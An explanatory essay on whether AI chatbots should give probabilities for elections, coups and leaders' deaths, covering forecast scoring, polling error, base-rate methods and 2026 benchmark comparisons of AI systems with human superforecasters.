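# Whether language models should give probabilities for elections, coups and leaders' deaths

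## What the model is asked for and why it is disputed

Governments, journalists, bookmakers and academics have long forecast political events by estimating how likely they are. People now also ask for such forecasts from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They might ask who will win the French presidential election in 2027, whether the army will overthrow their country's government this year, or whether their 84-year-old president will die in office.

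A model can give a probability, such as 70%, use a word like "likely", lay out the evidence without forecasting, or decline to forecast and refer the user to another source. The best models forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters, so ability is no longer the main obstacle to giving a number. The dispute is over whether a company should let its model give anyone who asks a probability for an event they may be able to influence.

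### Forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast is a stated chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. For example, "The incumbent has a 70% chance of winning the election on 12 May" is a probability forecast, but "The incumbent should be fine" is not, because nobody can measure its accuracy afterwards.

A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether the event happened, and the choice of rule can change the probability a good deal. Suppose soldiers in a country tried to seize power in six of the past 30 years and succeeded in two of them. Going by that record alone, the chance of an attempt this year is 20% and the chance of a successful overthrow is about 7%. A user who types "will there be a coup?" has not specified which of the two they mean. Similarly, if a president resigns from a hospital bed on Monday and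 dies on Thursday, the rule determines whether that counts as a death in office. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) points out that even a rain forecast involves choices of this kind, such as how much rain counts as none and where to record it.

Forecasts are calibrated if events given an x% chance happen about x% of the time, so roughly 60 of every 100 events put at 60% should occur. Höltgen uses a broader definition, under which a set of forecasts is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. This definition is easier to satisfy, and poor forecasts sometimes meet it. Suppose a forecaster gives one candidate a 90% chance of winning and a candidate in another country 10%, and then the first loses and the second wins. The probabilities add up to one and one event occurred, so the pair counts as calibrated, though both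 forecasts pointed the wrong way. The narrower definition groups forecasts by their stated probability, which reveals the failure when there are enough forecasts.

Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single election cannot show whether a 70% forecast was calibrated. A candidate with a 70% chance should lose three times in ten. Coup forecasts take even longer to check because coups are rare. A forecaster who gives each of 100 countries a 2% chance of a coup in a given year expects only two coups that year.

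Calibration also doesn't measure how informative forecasts are. In ten two-candidate races, someone who always gives the candidate listed first a 50% chance is calibrated if five of those candidates win, but the forecasts don't indicate who is more likely to win any race. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, does reflect this. Outcomes are coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who says 90% ten times and sees nine of the events occur is equally well calibrated but averages 0.09.

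Because the score squares the error, forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If the true chance is p and the stated chance is q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², or p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. With a true chance of 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% or hedging to 50% gives 0.25. Scores need careful interpretation when events are rare. If 2% of countries have a coup in a year, a forecaster who says 0% for every country averages 0.02, which looks very good, and one who says 2% for every country does only slightly better, at 0.0196.

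### Polls, projections, probabilities and prices

Four different percentages circulate during an election, and readers easily take one for another.

A poll measures what a sample of people say now, such as 48% naming candidate A. A vote-share projection estimates the final count. To make one, an analyst combines polls and adjusts for undecided voters and past polling errors, which might give, say, 52% for A and 48% for B. A probability of winning is the chance that A finishes ahead, and it depends on how wrong the projection might be. If errors in A's projected share follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, A's chance is about 84%, because B wins only if the projection overstates A's share by more than two points. With a standard deviation of four points, the same projection gives A a chance of about 69%. Someone who mistakes the 84% for a share of the vote will expect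 a landslide, although A leads the projection by only four points.

The last of the four is a price from a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 when A wins and trades at 84 cents, people can read the price as a probability of roughly 84%. Fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money until the vote can move the price away from what traders believe. The terms of the contract matter too, because the price reflects the chance of whatever triggers the payment.

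An example from Alaska shows how easily the numbers run together. It comes from Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, a web page with daily results from putting the same voter questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. On 1 November 2026 its summary of the race for governor gave three figures for the Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins: 48% of the vote in polls, an 87.5% chance on betting markets and about 49% of the chatbots' "picks". The summary, which the site credits to Claude Sonnet 5, calls the market figure "far stronger" than the chatbots' figure, as though both measured the same thing. But 48% is a large lead when the nearest opponent has 28.3%, and it fits comfortably with an 87.5% chance of winning. The 49% is neither a vote share nor a forecast. Voting Monitor asks which candidate best matches a priority, such as limiting oil and gas development, and counts the names that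 come back. (The poll figures themselves deserve some caution. A chart further down the same page has the Republican Bernadette Wilson ahead by 2.4 points.)

### How a chatbot differs from a forecasting website

A forecasting website normally shows every visitor the same page, with the current estimate, its past values and some account of the method. Anyone can return after the vote and compare the estimate with the result. A chatbot gives its estimate in a private conversation, so usually nobody else can check it later, and the answer may not include which evidence moved the estimate unless the user asks. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws a related contrast between search engines, which return a list of varied sources, and chatbots, which give a single fluent answer.

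The answer may also differ between users, depending on how they word the question, what they said earlier in the conversation and which chatbot they use. Voting Monitor put identical questions to four chatbots and found that at least one named a different candidate 42% of the time. Those questions were about matching candidates to priorities, so the figure doesn't measure how much the chatbots' forecasts would differ. Differences between users are harder to measure. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who described his politics to ChatGPT and then spent hours going through his ballot with it. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a user's existing leanings, leaving the user more confident but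 no better informed. If that happens with forecasts, supporters of opposing sides could each conclude that their own side is the favourite.

Yet a few companies supply most of these conversations. In a 2026 survey of 2,137 UK adults, 75.9% used ChatGPT, 29.7% used Gemini and 27.2% used Copilot (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, *How AI is shaping elections*, 2026). About half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). One company's decision about how its model handles election questions therefore affects a very large number of people, even if the answers they get vary.

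### How many voters use chatbots for election information

The best recent figure for the United States comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 people in October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of adults said they were doing so. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com noted in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) that this was 15% of chatbot users, and that the share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults.

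Other American surveys give different numbers because their questions differ. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August, 11% got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024. Only 4% would go to a chatbot first to check a news item about the midterms, while 37% would start with an internet search. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 adults, 56% never used chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44% might do so at least occasionally.

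British figures are higher. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the July 2024 general election and estimated that 13% had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. In the same survey, only 9% named chatbots when asked about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks. In 2026, Yousefi and colleagues found that 20.3% named chatbots as a source, and suggested that use may have more than doubled. That may somewhat overstate the growth, because the samples differ and 93.1% of the 2026 respondents had used a chatbot at some point, so the sample may lean towards people who are comfortable with the technology. However, a separate poll for the think tank Demos gave a similar figure. Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three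 voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reported that one in five voters had used an AI service to find out about the May 2026 local and devolved elections, though the services in that poll included the AI summaries on Google's search page.

Fewer people use a chatbot to help decide their vote. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of respondents in Scotland never used chatbots for anything to do with the May 2026 parliamentary election. About one in ten used one to research policies or candidates or to check claims, and 7% used one to help decide their vote (13% of those aged 16 to 24). The comparable figure in the UK-wide survey by Yousefi and colleagues was 4.5%.

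None of this shows how many people ask for forecasts. Among Pew's election users, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose. Neither the Fingerlakes1.com report nor Yousefi and colleagues list asking who will win as a purpose. The surveys also cover only elections, so they don't count questions about coups or leaders' deaths.

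### The case for answering and the case against

People who favour answering argue first that accurate public information is valuable. Campaigns, banks and investors can already pay for forecasts, and a chatbot can give an ordinary voter something similar at little or no cost. A number is also easier to act on than a description. Höltgen proves a version of this claim, showing that if forecasts are calibrated across sets of outcomes that matter equally to a person, the policy with the higher expected benefit will deliver the higher total benefit. A family wondering whether to leave the capital before a disputed vote, or an aid agency deciding where to store food, can weigh a 15% chance of a coup against the expense of preparing, which is hard to do with "tensions remain high". This early-warning argument also applies to a leader's death when the succession is unclear. Supporters can add that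 a user who gets no answer may turn to a worse source. They can also cite trials by Luettgau and colleagues with 2,858 people in the UK, in which researching political issues with a chatbot improved knowledge as much as searching the internet did, although those trials tested beliefs about subjects such as immigration and climate change rather than forecasts.

Opponents point out that political events, unlike the weather, depend on what people believe about them. A voter who hears that one candidate has a 95% chance may stay at home or switch to the likely winner. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, discussing chatbots and voting advice, has warned that many voters look for advice only in the last days of a campaign, when they have little time to reflect. A high probability of a coup could help cause one by persuading a hesitant officer that others are ready to join. It could also prompt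 the government to arrest the plotters and so prevent the coup. Opponents also fear that a stated chance of a leader's death might suggest to someone that killing the leader is feasible, and that where people can bet on the date, someone might profit by causing the death. They argue that a chatbot makes each of these dangers worse, because it can repeat the number to millions of people in private and cannot tell which of them are voters, plotters or would-be killers.

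## How to work out a probability for each kind of event

Forecasters can use the same procedure for an election, a coup and a leader's death. They fix the resolution criteria, choose comparable past cases and take the base rate, which is how often the event happened in those cases. Then they adjust it for what is different this time and check the result against their other forecasts. A model can follow the same steps, and if it shows them, a user who thinks the answer is wrong can find the step they disagree with.

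### The common procedure

The resolution criteria come first, because both the probability and the choice of past cases depend on them. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, use the 2020 US presidential race as an example. Suppose a forecaster expects Joe Biden to get 54% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of two points. Biden's chance of getting more votes than Donald Trump is then about 98%. But Gelman and colleagues assumed that he needed 51.7% to win the Electoral College, the state-by-state system that chooses the president, and his chance of reaching that was 87.5%.

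Forecasters usually start with a broad group of comparable cases, such as every country since 1950, because it contains plenty of events. Most of those events happened in places that have little in common with the country in question, so forecasters then move towards a narrower group, such as the same country under its current government. That group resembles the case more closely but may contain almost no events, which limits how far they can move towards it.

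How far to adjust an estimate for new evidence depends on how much more often that evidence appears before the event than at other times. News that appears equally often in both cases shouldn't change the estimate, however dramatic it is.

Some coherence checks are simple arithmetic. The candidates' chances must add up to 100%, a coup by June can't be more likely than a coup by December, and a successful coup can't be more likely than an attempted one. Other checks require some knowledge of politics. In September 2020 the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the election even if he won California. Gelman and colleagues thought this implausible, since a Republican who carried California would almost certainly be winning in a landslide, and concluded that the site's model treated errors in different states as too independent. They had caught a problem in their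 own model for *The Economist* in the same way. It gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which they thought looked too high, and they found bugs when they rechecked the code, though fixing them only lowered the figure to 98%. They also say estimates should be coherent over time, so a forecaster who expects their own estimate to be higher next week should raise it now.

Averaging several people's estimates usually helps too. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) used 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people made on 303 questions in the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament funded by the US government. Martin built a consensus that gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, and dropped the oldest forecasts. A formula then moved the consensus away from 50%, replacing p with p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5),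 so that 70% became 78%. This is usually done because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and hedges for the rest, which leaves a plain average too close to 50%. The consensus was better than any of the statistical models in the study at separating events that happened from events that didn't. However, the study's accuracy measure depends only on how the forecasts rank, and the adjustment doesn't change the ranking of the consensus forecasts, so the result supports the weighted averaging but doesn't show whether the adjustment helps. For rare events the adjustment is large, turning 2% into 0.3%. There is also little reason to apply it to ten answers from the same chatbot, which all draw on much the same evidence.

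### An election

Take a two-candidate race in an invented country where whoever gets more votes wins. On the eve of the vote, candidate A leads candidate B by 3 points in the average of the polls. A wins unless the polls have overstated that lead by more than 3 points. If polling errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, then

P(A wins) = Φ(lead ÷ σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the lead, and Φ is the normal cumulative function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given number of standard deviations. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. If σ is 5 points, 3 ÷ 5 is 0.6 and A's chance is 73%. If σ is 3 points, 3 ÷ 3 is 1 and the chance is 84%.

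The lead comes from the polls, but σ has to come from past polling errors. Many studies report the error in one candidate's share of the vote, so it's easy to use a σ that is half the right size. In a two-candidate race, each point that A loses goes to B, so an error of 2 points in A's share is an error of 4 points in the lead.

AAPOR (2025), the professional association of American pollsters, compared national polls from the final two weeks of each American presidential election since 2000 with the result. On average, the polls overstated the Democrats' lead by 3.7 points in 2020 and 2.5 in 2024, and understated it by 3.3 in 2000 and 3.0 in 2012. The other three errors were under 1.5 points. The root mean square of all seven errors is about 2.5 points, but seven elections is a small sample, so it is sensible to round up to 3.

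Polls of individual states are less accurate. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues) compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014. A typical poll missed a candidate's share by 3.5 points, or about 7 points on the lead. Averaging several polls removes only some of that error, because pollsters have trouble reaching the same people and make similar guesses about who will vote. This shared error averaged about 2 points on the share, or 4 on the lead. For a bell curve, the standard deviation (σ) is about 1.25 times the average error, which gives 5 points on the lead.

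| Lead | σ = 3 (average of national polls) | σ = 5 (average of polls in a state race) | σ = 7 (one poll in a state race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 63% | 58% | 56% |
| 3 points | 84% | 73% | 67% |
| 5 points | 95% | 84% | 76% |
| 10 points | over 99% | 98% | 92% |

Five points is also a reasonable starting figure for national elections outside the United States. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, collected polls from 351 elections in 45 countries. In legislative elections, averages of polls from the last week missed the share of parties with at least 20% of the vote by 2.3 points. That implies a σ of nearly 6 points if polls overstate one big party by as much as they understate the other, and about 4 if the two errors are unrelated, as they may be where many parties compete.

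These figures are for the end of a campaign. Two hundred days before a presidential election, the average error in Jennings and Wlezien's data was 5.9 points on a candidate's share. In a two-candidate race, that makes σ roughly 15 points, so A's 3-point lead gives A only a 58% chance of winning. This early, forecasters give more weight to other evidence, such as economic growth and the president's approval rating.

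A common mistake is to take σ from the margin of error that pollsters publish. For a poll of 800 people, this margin is about 3.5 points either way on a candidate's share, and it covers only random variation in who is sampled. Someone who averaged ten such polls and assumed that their errors were independent would get a σ of just over 1 point and give A a chance of more than 99%. But the published 95% ranges contained the actual result for only 73% of the Senate polls that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues examined.

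The US midterm elections of November 2026 show how large the shared error can be. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. According to Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average, and did so in 18 of 22 Senate races. The typical miss since 1998, in either direction, is 2.8 points. If each race's error were independent and equally likely to favour either party, Democrats would beat their averages in at least 18 of 22 races about once in 460 elections. The polls missed by almost 10 points in Georgia and by about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. With a σ of 3, a 9-point miss should happen about once in 370 races, so 3 is clearly too small for a single state.

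The national polling average was also inaccurate that year. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026), an Axios report, compares a final average of 8.9 points for the national House vote with a result of roughly 13, which Morris expected to reach about 14 as the count went on.

Shared error matters most for questions that combine several races, such as who will control the Senate. Suppose party A leads by 3 points in each of three states, with a σ of 5, and party B needs to win all three. B has a 27% chance in each. Multiplying gives 2%, which is right only if the errors are independent. If all three states had exactly the same error, B would win either all of them or none, so its chance would be 27%. More realistically, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 4 points and each state's own part 3 points (which combine to 5). B's chance is then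 about 11%, more than five times the result of multiplying. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, points out that errors in the same direction can change expectations for a whole chamber, and lists two races that Democrats won after trailing in the final average, for governor of Texas and for a Senate seat in South Carolina.

Unless there is a specific reason to expect an error in one direction, it is safer to centre the curve for shared polling error on zero and keep σ large. The last error may not return, partly because pollsters change their methods after a bad year. Polls overstated the Democrats in three presidential elections in a row, by an average of 2.7 points across all contests in 2024. A forecaster who shifted every 2026 average towards the Republicans by that amount would have turned a 3.5-point miss into one of more than 6 points. AAPOR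 had already noted that the midterm polls of 2018 and 2022 didn't share the presidential pattern. Morris blames most of the 2026 miss on how pollsters decided who was likely to vote, with the models that relied most on people's past voting doing worst.

The result should be rounded because it is sensitive to its inputs. In the Biden example, lowering the expected share by half a point cuts the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, and raising the standard deviation from 2 points to 3 cuts it by about 10. Nobody can measure public opinion to half a point, so the method supports "about 73%" or "roughly three in four", but not "73.4%".

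Two-round elections, such as France's, need extra steps because a candidate must reach the run-off and then beat whoever else is in it. Suppose candidate A has an 80% chance of reaching the run-off. If A gets there, the opponent will be B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, and A has a 55% chance of beating B and a 40% chance of beating C. A's overall chance of winning is 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.4), or about 39%. A poll of A against B alone would have made A look like the favourite.

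The formula also assumes that officials count the votes honestly. Polls measure how people intend to vote, which Gelman and colleagues distinguish from the official count. The two can differ if people can't vote or officials reject their ballots. In a country where the government controls the count, past polling errors are the wrong comparison. It is better to start with the record of that government and others like it, including whether any of them has ever let itself lose an election.

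### A coup

Coups have no equivalent of polls, so the base rate matters more, and it depends heavily on what counts as a coup. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an open, illegal attempt by soldiers or other powerful people inside the state to remove the country's leader. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. The definition leaves out rebellions, mass protests, foreign invasions such as the one that removed Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979, and leaders who seize extra powers. A user who asks whether the government "will be overthrown" may well mean to include some of these, which makes the probability higher than that of a coup alone.

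Powell and Thyne still update their dataset. They have tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and have warned that substantial revisions are coming. The dataset lists coups by country and gives no yearly rate, but a rate is easy to work out. Noon Post, a news site that draws on their data, counts 492 attempts worldwide since the 1950s. The number of independent countries has grown from around 80 in 1950 to nearly 200, so the period contains something like 11,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), and the long-run rate is about 4% per country per year. Attempts have been rarer recently. Noon Post counts at least ten successful and seven failed attempts since 2020, a little under 2% per country per year over five or six years.

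Suppose an invented country has had one coup attempt in the past 50 years. Its own record and the recent worldwide rate are both about 2% a year, so that is the starting estimate, or prior. Then the president dismisses the head of the army and replaces the commanders of the units around the capital. Suppose such upheavals occur in half of the years with a coup attempt and a tenth of the years without one. Out of 1,000 years in countries like this, 20 have an attempt, and 10 of those also have an upheaval. Of the 980 years without an attempt, 98 have an upheaval. The probability of an attempt in a year with an upheaval is therefore 10 out of 108 (10 + 98), or about 9%.

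The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds are 2 to 98, and multiplying by five makes them 10 to 98, which is 10 chances in 108, or about 9.3%. This is Bayes' rule, and the five is called the likelihood ratio. Nobody knows its value precisely. If it were three, the answer would be about 6%, and if it were ten, about 17%, so "somewhere around one in ten" is a more honest answer than "9.3%".

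The probability has to cover the same period as the question. A steady risk of 2% a year is about 0.17% a month, because 1 − 0.98^(1/12) = 0.0017. Using the yearly rate for a question about the next month therefore overstates the chance about twelvefold. Over a four-year presidential term, the same risk adds up to almost 8%. After an upheaval in the army, though, the risk is probably not steady. Officers who expect to lose their posts have a reason to move quickly, so the risk over the next few weeks may be much more than a twelfth of the year's risk.

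Confusing attempted coups with successful ones roughly doubles the estimated probability. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, gives 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024 in Powell and Thyne's data, or about half of the attempts. In the invented country, a 9% chance of an attempt therefore means a 4 or 5% chance that a coup removes the president. Other datasets define coups differently. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realised coups, 408 attempted ones and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Even without the conspiracies, its total is nearly twice that of Powell and Thyne. A forecaster who takes the base rate from one dataset and judges the outcome by the other's rules will start with an estimate that is wrong by a large factor.

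The choice of comparison group can distort the estimate even more. According to Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa*, Africa had 226 coup attempts between 1950 and 2025. Sudan had 18 of them, or about one every four years since its independence in 1956, while nine of Africa's 54 countries have never had one. The continent's average since independence, roughly 7% per country per year, is far too low for Sudan and probably too high for those nine. The worldwide average has the same problem because it combines countries as different as Sudan and Norway.

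A forecaster can combine a country's own record with the worldwide rate by treating the worldwide rate as extra years of observation. Suppose the worldwide rate is 2% a year and the forecaster counts it as 40 years, which adds 0.8 of an attempt. A country with three attempts in its own 40-year history then gets (3 + 0.8) ÷ (40 + 40), or about 5%, and a country with none gets 1% instead of an implausible zero. The choice of 40 is a judgement, and a forecaster who thinks countries differ a lot should choose a smaller number, so that each country's own record counts for more.

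Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. If two newspapers report the same dismissal, multiplying the odds by five for each report raises the 2% to 34%, even though the second report adds almost no information. A forecaster makes a similar mistake by choosing a group of unstable countries for the base rate and then raising the estimate because the country is unstable.

An announcement that the government has foiled a plot is especially hard to weigh. Powell and Thyne left plots and rumours out of their data partly because governments have reason to invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. They rejected around 800 of the 1,259 doubtful entries they checked from earlier coup datasets, including 167 that involved no open challenge to the leader. If governments that face no threat announce plots almost as often as governments that face one, the likelihood ratio is close to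 one and an announcement should barely change the estimate.

### A death in office

Suppose the president of an invented country is a 75-year-old man with no known illness and several years left in his term, and we want the probability that he will die in office, from any cause, within the next 12 months. The natural starting point is the country's official life table, which gives the chance that a person of a given age and sex will die within a year. Suppose it gives 3.5%, close to the American and British figures for men in their mid-seventies.

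Life tables describe ordinary people, who are very rarely assassinated, so a leader's risk of assassination needs a separate figure. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader (*Hit or Miss?*, 2009). In the later decades of their data, a leader had about a 0.3% chance of being assassinated in a given year. Only about one attempt in five was fatal, so using the rate of attempts would overstate this part of the risk about fivefold.

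The president's chance of surviving both dangers for the year is 0.965 × 0.997, or 96.2%, so his chance of dying in office is 3.8%. Adding the two risks gives the same answer, because both are small. Assassination makes up less than a tenth of the total, and even if this president faced three times the usual risk of assassination, the total would rise only to 4.4%. If he were 80 instead of 75, it would be around 6%. Assassination makes up a larger share of the risk for young leaders. A man of 45 in a rich country has an annual risk from the life table of about 0.3%, so the two risks would be about equal, though the total would still be well under 1%.

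The life table probably overstates the risk for a healthy president. It averages over everyone of his age, including people in hospices and people who have been poor all their lives. A man who travels, gives long speeches and has doctors close by is likely to be healthier than that average. If his risk from natural causes is 30% below the table's, his total falls to about 2.7%. The size of the reduction is uncertain because some leaders hide serious illness, and appearing only in edited footage is weak evidence of health.

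Rumours about a leader's health raise the estimate, using the same method as for the coup. How much depends on how often such rumours circulate about leaders who then survive the year. Old rulers attract them constantly, particularly where the press isn't free and nobody outside the leader's circle can check them. If they appear in half of the years in which a leader of this age dies and in a quarter of the other years, the likelihood ratio is two, and 3.8% becomes about 7%. A confirmed admission to hospital with heart failure is much stronger evidence. With a ratio of ten, the estimate would be 28%. But the life table is no longer the best comparison for a leader with a known heart condition, and the forecaster should look for survival rates among patients of his age with the same condition.

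Over a longer period, the annual risk rises as the president ages. If the natural risk grows by about a tenth each year, he has roughly a 21% chance of dying within five years, assuming he stays in office for as long as he lives. Multiplying the one-year risk of 3.8% by five gives 19%, which is slightly too low.

But a president may not stay in office that long, and forecasters confuse leaving office with dying. If the question is whether he will still be president in a year, then resignation, defeat, impeachment and a coup all count, and together they may be far more likely than death. He could have a 20% chance of being gone and only a 3.8% chance of dying. The other ways of leaving also reduce his chance of dying in office, because he may leave before he dies. If there is an election in six months, he has an even chance of losing it, and a loser hands over at once, then he faces the full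 risk for the first half of the year and, on average, half of it for the second. His chance of dying in office falls from 3.8% to a little under 3%, though his chance of dying from natural causes within the year stays the same.

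## How accurate the models are and what their forecasts are worth

A model can follow all of these steps and still forecast badly, so its probabilities have to be compared with what happened. Two organisations regularly compare AI systems with accomplished human forecasters. In 2026 neither could tell whether the best AI systems or the best humans were more accurate.

### ForecastBench and FutureEval

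ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts proved unusually accurate. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from published series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The best AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, did worse than the superforecasters, but if the two were equally accurate, a shortfall at least that large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The figure was between 14% and 16% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These percentages are too high to rule out equal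 accuracy, but they don't prove it. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in provisional results. The institute thinks market questions are in some ways the better test, because they often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

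Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a series called FutureEval, in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 questions on politics, economics, technology, sport and other subjects, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions, combined their forecasts and compared the result with the professionals' combined forecast.

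For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b ÷ p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and p is the probability the professionals gave it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points per question in the spring (one-sided p = 0.247). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they led by 0.26 points in the summer (two-sided p = 0.935). Neither lead is statistically significant. The third column of the table converts each score into the probability that the bots would typically have given an outcome to which the professionals gave 70%.

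| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' figure when professionals gave 70% | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% | No |

The bots in the 2024 rows ran on models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, and their scores don't show what current models can do. The questions also change every season, so some of the difference in scores between rows is luck.

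Individual bots are a little further behind than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer, when bots took four of the top ten places. Adding more bots to a team does not always help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten.

### Specialised systems and ordinary chatbots

Most of the leading entries in these tests are programs that put one or more models through a long research process, unlike the chatbots people use every day. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards old or irrelevant material and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces a final number. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes trying a similar system from a company called FutureSearch on a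 question about the common cold. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. A chatbot might answer the same question in a few seconds, after one search or none.

Metaculus also enters some simple bots, which are closer to what a chatbot user gets. Each one searches the news, gives the results to a model with a prompt of about 30 lines, asks for five forecasts and combines them. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these bots came 2nd out of 96. In spring 2026 the best, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173, because the specialised systems had improved faster. Longer reasoning also made a large difference. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other simple bots when set to reason at length and 4.6 at its standard setting, and the longer-reasoning version won in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested.

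Metaculus' *FutureEval* page estimates that a good research process improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. If that is still roughly right, a chatbot that can search and runs on a late-2026 model should forecast about as well as the specialised systems did in early 2026, when they were already close to the professionals. This is an extrapolation, and it doesn't cover quick answers from small, free models. A company that wants to rely on the parity results should test the product its users have, with the same search tools and reasoning limit.

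### Three objections to the tests

The first complaint is about ForecastBench's human forecasts. Its 39 superforecasters made them once, in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering newer questions ever since. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better in teams that discuss and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair, and ForecastBench can't show that AI matches a good human team working today.

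FutureEval mostly avoids this problem. Its professionals have three days to answer the same new questions as the bots, and can read and discuss one another's forecasts. In July Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus, whose professionals had led every season "by a large margin", but the spring results, published in September, no longer showed a large margin. FutureEval can't test long-range forecasting, since all the spring questions resolved by May.

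A more serious worry is that a model can do well on market questions by repeating the market price. ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before forecasts are due, and the institute had earlier found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how much entrants add to the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price on the due date, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The due-date price is a demanding standard because it reflects ten more days of news than the price entrants saw. But three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than if they had copied the older price.

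Cassi's system and the superforecasters come closest to beating the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 lower than the due-date price's and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower, each on the questions they had answered. Either result would be significant if it were the only one tested, and it is reasonable to read them that way because other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests. The superforecasters could also see the price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So copying the price explains most of the field's performance, but it probably doesn't explain why the best AI system does about as well as the best humans.

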